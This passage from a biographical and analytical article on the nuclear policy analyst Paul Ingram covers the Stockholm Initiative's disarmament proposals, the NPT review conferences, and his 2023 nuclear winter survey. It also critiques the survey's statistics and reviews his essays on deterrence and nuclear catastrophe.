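The Stockholm Initiative adopted 22 proposals, titled *Stepping Stones for Advancing Nuclear Disarmament*, in Berlin in February 2020. Thirteen were for nuclear-armed states, and included tightening negative security assurances, setting up crisis hotlines, reporting on arsenals, and extending New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The other nine were for all states or all NPT members, and included supporting the test ban, involving young people, and visiting Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

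Sweden's paper, like the Trident Commission, had raised no-first-use and sole-purpose declarations. The milder Berlin text mentioned neither and asked the nuclear-weapon states to "discuss and take practical measures" to reduce the weapons' role. This may be because seven of the initiative's members were allies under American nuclear protection. Ingram noted that Japan had opposed a similar change in American policy under Barack Obama.

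In early 2021, Wallström's successor, Ann Linde, raised the proposals with the new Biden administration's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and then wrote to the administration with her Canadian and German colleagues. In the Arms Control Association's *Can Disarmament Be Revived?* (2021), she described the proposals as "honest suggestions" for measures possible in the existing security situation.

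### The abolitionist objection

Some supporters of the TPNW thought the method was a mistake. Ingram often heard at meetings that it revived the discredited step-by-step approach. For the fullest version of the argument, he cited two papers by the political scientist Kjølv Egeland, *Who Stole Disarmament?* (2020) and *Nuclear Weapons and Adversarial Politics* (2021). The second paper addresses the complaint that the TPNW would divide the NPT's members and undermine their consensus.

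In Ingram's summary, abolitionists say that the nuclear-weapon states have repeatedly made disarmament commitments and then backtracked, and did not seriously consider giving up deterrence even in the good conditions after the Cold War. They argue that exaggerating the agreement on disarmament therefore legitimises the status quo. Ritchie and Egeland call the campaign that led to the TPNW a "diplomacy of resistance", which aimed to delegitimise nuclear weapons. A method that treats the states that own them with respect works against that aim and gives governments something to support instead of the treaty.

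Sweden is the best evidence for this last point, since it declined to sign the TPNW while leading the Initiative. Linde said it declined because of a series of shortcomings in the treaty. Other members supported both the Initiative and the treaty.

Ingram accepted that there were "good reasons" to suspect bad faith. But only nuclear-armed states can dismantle their weapons, and he argued that pressure from much weaker states makes officials in those nuclear-armed states more defensive. Shame works only if the accused agree they have done wrong, and these governments believe that deterrence keeps the peace. He did not oppose the TPNW, and thought it could supply the vision in the first step of his cycle. Emily Enright and Eva-Nour Repussard later argued, in a paper listed on BASIC's *The Stockholm Initiative* page, that the treaty and the Stepping Stones Approach reinforce each other.

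Ingram's argument about shame is convincing, but his broader claim that pressure backfires is weaker, partly because of his own evidence. He reported that the nuclear-weapon states became less hostile to the TPNW after it entered into force in January 2021, so pressure seems to have changed at least their tone. He later gave the Initiative's patient diplomacy some of the credit, and both may have helped.

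Patient engagement also had a long record of failure by then, and the method offers weaker states no recourse if a nuclear-armed government listens politely and changes nothing. In his report, Ingram does tell these states to confront governments that insist on their freedom to threaten states without nuclear weapons, but that is hard to distinguish from pressure.

The two sides are fairly close in practice. In a 2025 report on Nordic disarmament policy, Brodén, Jonter, Egeland and three colleagues suggested using the Stockholm Initiative for practical work on reducing nuclear risks.

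### What came of it

In December 2021 Ingram wrote that it was "too early to point to any concrete successes". A possible success came on 3 January 2022, when the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Both the Swedish paper and the BASIC report had called for such a declaration in 2019. But the Initiative's influence is uncertain, because the words were Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's from 1985, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had already repeated them in June 2021.

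Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the joint declaration and hinted that it might use nuclear weapons. By the following year, the pledge increasingly looked like a meaningless "bumper sticker", according to *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* (Paul and Ingram, 2023). Its signatories had given up nothing to make it, and it reassured few people once one of them went to war.

The war also divided the Initiative. Most members wanted to condemn the invasion in their opening statement to the Review Conference, which the pandemic had delayed until August 2022. Indonesia, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan thought this would compromise the group's neutrality and left their names off it. Paul and Ingram acknowledged that condemning Russia conflicted with a method that depends on drawing every nuclear-weapon state into dialogue.

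Russia then rejected the final document because of its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying. Ingram had expected the most damaging dispute to be about whether the promises of 2000 and 2010 still counted, but the draft reaffirmed them. It also regretted the lack of progress on universal security assurances and called on the nuclear-weapon states to reduce the role of their weapons.

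Paul and Ingram wrote that adopting the draft would have been a substantial success, partly due to the Initiative. They conceded that the draft had no formal status and that other objections might have blocked it anyway. Officials from nuclear-weapon states told one of their roundtables that the Initiative had helped to restore an atmosphere of cooperation. This is encouraging, but the officials were anonymous, and BASIC and Emergent Change organised the roundtables.

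Sweden and Finland had meanwhile applied to join NATO. An article in War on the Rocks described them as traditional "bridge-builders" between America's allies and the abolitionists, and reported fears that membership would end that role. Paul and Ingram recommended adding non-aligned members, possibly including Malaysia, and giving more of the leadership to states outside NATO's nuclear umbrella.

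Fourteen of the Stockholm Initiative's original sixteen states signed its *Stepping up efforts* (2024), a working paper for the next Review Conference. Indonesia and New Zealand did not. The paper does not explain why, and not signing it doesn't mean they left the group. Nine of the fourteen were by then under American nuclear protection, compared with seven of the original sixteen. The paper also proposed work on a binding assurance for states "in compliance with" their NPT obligations, a condition close to the exception that Ingram and Downman had wanted to narrow.

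Of the 22 proposals, the extension of New START was the most clearly carried out. The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office. Linde first raised the Initiative with Blinken around then, so the Initiative probably had little to do with the decision. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired, according to the summary of Chatham House's *Can the NPT review conference stop a new nuclear arms race?* (2026).

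Britain moved in the opposite direction on assurances. Its 2021 policy review raised its warhead ceiling and, in Ingram's reading, also widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons against states without them. Some of the remaining proposals, such as engaging with young people, are too open-ended to judge.

The next Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026, the third in a row to fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

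Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, which in 2015 was the proposed Middle East zone. This partly defends Ingram's method, since a modest disarmament proposal could hardly have settled the war in Ukraine or the dispute with Iran. But Do Hung Viet, president of the 2026 conference, said that more than one section of the text had caused difficulties, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament as well.

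It is unclear how active the Stockholm Initiative has been since 2024. The TPNW's members have continued separately, and IPPNW, an international physicians' group, addressed the treaty's first review conference in New York on 3 December 2026 (IPPNW, 2026).

In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Ingram suggests adapting the method to catastrophic risks other than nuclear weapons. He had already tried a version of it through the Middle East Treaty Organisation. In his London garden in 2016, he and Sharon Dolev had the idea of drafting a treaty for the zone themselves and asking officials from the region to improve it. They hoped this would get the officials to discuss what a zone would need instead of whether one was possible.

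## Nuclear catastrophe research at Cambridge and later work, 2021-2026

Ingram had joined CSER by December 2021 as academic programme manager and senior research associate. CSER said in February 2022 that he worked on a programme called A Science of Global Risk. He had recently stopped directing Emergent Change, according to the podcast The Voices of War, which interviewed him that year.

His years of teaching systems thinking had already led him to see global threats as connected. At a conference panel in 2023, he said climate change could cause migration on a scale that puts populist governments under great pressure to react harshly, and a government with nuclear weapons may then be tempted to use them. He also told CSER that nobody can eliminate such threats, so the task is less to assert control than to find an accommodation and understand the risks better.

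Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made nuclear war the most pressing of these threats. Ingram wrote about the war for *Metro* and appeared in a Channel 4 documentary on whether Vladimir Putin might use a nuclear weapon (CSER, *Paul Ingram responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). The war seems to have changed his research. In online comments that probably date from the war's early weeks, he wrote that in some thirty years of work on nuclear policy he had "consciously steered clear" of scenarios for nuclear use and of its consequences. He now wanted to study how a war might escalate, what ways out each side would have at each stage, and what even a limited nuclear exchange would do.

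### The nuclear winter experiment

After a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for up to a decade. The resulting cold would ruin harvests far from the fighting. This idea, called nuclear winter, became widely known in the 1980s. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) examined how much people in Britain and the United States still knew about it, and whether knowing more would change how they wanted their governments to respond to a nuclear attack.

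On 25 January 2023 he surveyed 1,500 people in each country through Prolific, an online survey company. Half of the participants in each country first said how much they had heard about nuclear winter and guessed how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a war between the United States and Russia. They then spent a minute looking at two infographics. One explained how nuclear winter works, and the other gave estimates of its scale for three sizes of war, with a warning that scientists disagree about these estimates. The other half, the control group, saw neither the questions nor the infographics. Ingram does not say in his report whether he divided people at random.

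Everyone then read two fictional news items from July 2023. In the first, Ukraine fires 40 missiles deep into Russia, and three experts argue over how the West should respond if Russia uses nuclear weapons. One wants nuclear retaliation, another wants NATO to join the war with conventional forces, and the third sees an opening for negotiation. In the second, Russia detonates three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants rated five possible responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum.

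Three such explosions are far too few to cause a nuclear winter. The infographics are relevant to the decision only because a Western nuclear strike could lead to a much larger war, and Ingram saw little evidence that leaders could stop escalation once it began.

Few people said they knew a lot about nuclear winter. In Britain, 1.6% claimed good knowledge from recent academic studies, 3.2% from recent media and 5.4% from the debates of the 1980s. The American figures were 5.2%, 7.5% and 9.1%. Ingram called the idea "a lingering cultural memory" in the press release (University of Cambridge, 2023). The release reads as if all 3,000 participants answered these questions, but according to the survey design only half did. The percentages also leave out anyone who knew a little.

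Fewer than one in five participants supported a nuclear strike on Russia, while 84% in Britain and 78% in the United States supported attempting strict global sanctions. All participants were told that the more forceful options risked a wider nuclear war, and this warning probably kept support for the strike down in both groups.

The table shows how many people in each group supported a nuclear strike. The p-values, which are not Ingram's own, come from applying a standard two-sided test for comparing two proportions to the counts he published.

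| Participants | Uninformed | Informed | Fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points | 0.15 |
| US | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points | 0.08 |
| Both countries | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 3.3 points | 0.02 |
| US Democrat voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) | 8.8 points | 0.002 |
| UK Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) | 11.0 points | 0.06 |

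CSER publicised these results as falls of 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain, and the survey got coverage in *Forbes*, the *Daily Mail* and *El Mundo*, among others listed in CSER's *Opinion Poll Survey* (2023). Those percentages are relative. In absolute terms support fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points, or roughly one participant in 30. (The counts in the table would give relative falls of 17% and 14%. The publicised figures come from slightly different percentages, probably because the groups were not exactly 750 strong.)

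Ingram writes that all the statistics in his report's main section are significant at the 95% level, but he names no test. Significance at that level means a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the infographics made no difference. By that standard, neither country's result is significant on its own, nor is the result for Conservatives. A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall in support, would halve the p-values, bringing the American and Conservative results below 0.05 but not the British one.

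The effect is significant when the two countries are combined, though the data are compatible with a fall of between about 0.4 and 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size in one country, Ingram would have needed about 2,300 people in each group, three times as many as he had.

The result for Democrats is much stronger, and they account for the entire American fall. Thirty fewer Democrats supported a strike in the informed group, while the number of other Americans supporting one was slightly higher, at 65 against 62. Ingram reports only that the effect was more pronounced among voters for the governing parties. He does not explain why he would have expected this or say how many groups he compared. A p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after a correction for testing ten groups, so the finding deserves a follow-up, but it is odd enough that somebody should repeat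 it before relying on it.

It is also unclear what changed people's minds. Unlike the control group, the informed group had just estimated how many millions would die from blast and radiation as well as from hunger. Thinking about mass death might reduce support for retaliation even if people learn nothing about soot. Ingram asked all participants how far the risk of killing civilians in other countries or causing a global famine had affected their answers, but his report doesn't give the results, which would have helped to settle this.

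The report shows signs of haste elsewhere. It swaps the British and American counts in one place. It also puts support for retaliation at 20.7% among American men and 14.1% among American women, which fits the national total only if about four in five American participants were men.

The experiment therefore gives modest evidence that a minute of information and questions about nuclear war makes people slightly less willing to retaliate. Ingram went further, calling for urgent public education in all nuclear-armed states and arguing that deterrence is less stable if leaders make decisions without knowing the worst consequences.

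His own finding complicates this, because if people who know about nuclear winter are less willing to retaliate, the threat of retaliation that deterrence depends on becomes less believable. But the same knowledge also makes striking first less attractive, since the attacker's own population might starve. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether both sides know the same things, which is a good reason to provide the education in every nuclear-armed state.

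The survey also can't show what leaders know. John Gower, a retired naval officer who sat on the 2023 panel with Ingram, spent six years briefing British ministers on nuclear weapons. He said that one minister with primary responsibility for the weapons fell asleep 20 minutes into an hour's briefing.

### How bad would a nuclear winter be?

The estimates on the infographic came from climate and crop modelling by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022). The smallest war they modelled used the equivalent of about 100 Hiroshima bombs, roughly 0.1% of Ingram's estimate of the combined explosive power of the American and Russian arsenals, and caused more than 200 million deaths from famine. In the largest, an all-out war between the United States and Russia, about five billion people starved.

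Other scientists doubt that the effects would be so severe. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported in 2018 that a limited war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter. Ingram thought that scepticism within the nuclear-weapon states seemed to come from this study.

The disagreement is mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, above the weather, where it can stay for years. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that existing studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. They disagree about whether burning cities would put that much there.

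Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose as high as 23 kilometres because sunlight heated the soot in it, and it stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. Ingram said this strongly supported the idea that nuclear explosions would have a similar effect. The wildfires do show that sunlight can lift sooty smoke that high, but they can't show how much soot a modern city would produce, which depends on what the buildings contain, how much of it burns and how the fires spread.

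In 2023 Ingram was waiting for a study that Congress had requested from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. He expected it in 2024, but *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* came out in June 2025 and did not settle the dispute. The study included no modelling of its own and did not estimate what any particular war would do to the climate. It found major uncertainties at every stage between the explosions and their effects on society. These were relatively large for the fires and their smoke, for ecosystem services such as farming, and for the behaviour of people and economies. The committee recommended that scientists run different models on common scenarios and compare the results.

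The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (2025) reports that the message at the launch was to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The committee's largest scenario for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, while the figure of five billion deaths on Ingram's infographic assumes about 4,400.

Ross, a doctoral student in history, points out that since the 1980s the scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted them. He argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a nuclear first strike makes much less sense if the attacker would starve too. That is a good reason to want outsiders to check the laboratories' models, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a city would produce. Ross accepts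 that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate and that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

Ingram told the 2023 panel that the global effects of nuclear war were still unknown and that there were "big error bars" at both ends of the causal chain. In the same discussion, however, he cited a figure of at least five billion deaths, which he said came from the most sophisticated modelling he had seen. His practical argument doesn't depend on that figure, because a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons should take account of even a moderate chance of global famine. Public education is harder, because an honest account would have to explain that estimates range from severe global famine to little global cooling, and that might move people less than Ingram's infographics did.

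### How seriously to take Russian threats

The 2023 panel took place at an event for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The third speaker was Patricia Lewis, who directed research on international security at Chatham House. Ingram was concerned that Western governments were taking Russia's nuclear threats less seriously than they had a year earlier. He thought nuclear weapons were most likely to be used if Russia kept losing in Ukraine until Putin's position at home was in danger and he had run out of other options.

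An audience member objected that it was surely rational to discount the threats, since Russia had not acted on them. Ingram answered that Russia was certainly capable of a large nuclear strike, and that pushing Putin to the edge was "playing with fire". Lewis also saw a danger in making too much of the threats, because if Putin appeared to gain from them, other leaders would conclude that nuclear weapons were worth having. Gower said he totally agreed.

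Ingram was talking about what might happen in this war, and Lewis about what other governments would learn from it, so they could both be right. But their concerns support opposite decisions when a government is considering, for example, whether to send Ukraine a weapon that Russia has warned against. Ingram acknowledged that there were no easy answers. He was also blunter about his own diplomacy than in his written work, telling the audience that the Stockholm Initiative had partly succeeded in raising the issues but had so far had "zero success" in getting anything implemented.

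### Two essays on deterrence and its failure

In 2024 Ingram co-wrote two essays for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. He wrote the first, *The extreme nature of nuclear deterrence*, with the American writer Ward Wilson. Wilson and Ingram (2024) accepted that nuclear threats can dissuade states from aggression, but argued that the threats do lasting damage even when they work. A country that has lived under a threat of annihilation finds it hard to trust whoever made it, just as nobody would trust a neighbour who had threatened to kill their children. This distrust makes it harder for governments to cooperate on climate change and other shared dangers.

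The essay's main example is its weakest part. Wilson and Ingram write that Putin's nuclear reminders in early 2022 appear to be the root cause of many Europeans' resentment of him, even given the destruction in Ukraine. The invasion is a much simpler explanation. They also note that analysts struggle to say how Putin's words differed from earlier implied threats, such as the British defence secretary Geoff Hoon's against Iraq in 2002. If the words were so similar, something else probably explains the stronger reaction. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev also managed to negotiate while each could destroy the other's country. Nuclear threats may well damage trust, but that damage is difficult to separate from the effects of the hostility that leads governments to make them.

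In the essay, Wilson and Ingram also went beyond the small changes of the Stepping Stones Approach. They said that states should give up the belief that nuclear weapons are essential, because other means of deterrence, which they did not specify, are likely to be more credible. They still preferred the nuclear-weapon states to change together, and hoped that China would use its turn chairing the five states' regular talks, from August 2024, to start a discussion of whether nuclear deterrence is useful at all.

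A month later, Ingram and Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to NATO, considered what would happen if deterrence failed. In *How would humans react to nuclear catastrophe?*, Thomson and Ingram (2024) argued that researchers had concentrated on physical effects and had barely begun to study the collapse of trade, government and social order, which could be just as destructive. In 1945, trains were running into Hiroshima within three days because people did not understand radiation. They suggested that today tens of millions would flee. They assumed the war would take place in the northern hemisphere. At least 70% of world trade is within or with that hemisphere, and about 60% of the world's servers are in the United States, so countries that were not bombed could lose their markets, communications and finances almost at once.

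Thomson and Ingram proposed a global study of how nuclear war would affect basic needs such as water, food, shelter and health. Governments could then prepare, for instance by setting up seed banks and agreeing in advance on who would coordinate the response. The National Academies committee later confirmed part of their diagnosis, finding that human behaviour was one of the largest sources of uncertainty.

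Preparing for nuclear war may also make it seem survivable, and so easier to risk. Thomson and Ingram instead expected that planning for the aftermath would familiarise leaders with the consequences and make them more careful. The effect may depend on what the planners find. A plan that shows how little a government could do would be a strong warning, while a reassuring one might be dangerous. The case for planning is clearest for countries without nuclear weapons, which can't start such a war but could still suffer a famine because of one.

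### Research affiliate and strategic analyst

By January 2025 CSER listed Ingram among its alumni, as a research affiliate and former academic programme manager. The two 2024 essays already carry the newer title, although the website may have updated it after publication. Ingram is a strategic analyst at Oxford Process, where his profile emphasises his experience of great-power conflict but gives no starting date.

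Ingram has apparently said nothing specific in public about the use of AI in nuclear command, and his few public remarks on AI have been general. For example, he said in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's podcast *Existential Risk* (2023) that advances once expected to take ten years had taken less than two.

In August 2025, two months after his UnHerd article on Trident, he told The i Paper that the risk of nuclear conflict was "massively higher than should be tolerable". He thought it had risen significantly in the last few years, and probably in the last couple of months. Judging the risk intolerable doesn't require a precise probability. As Lewis had explained to the 2023 panel, risk combines the probability of an event with the harm it would do, and nuclear conflict would do so much harm that even a small probability makes a large risk. But his view that the risk had probably risen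 in the last couple of months depends on a change in probability, which Lewis had called very hard to calculate.
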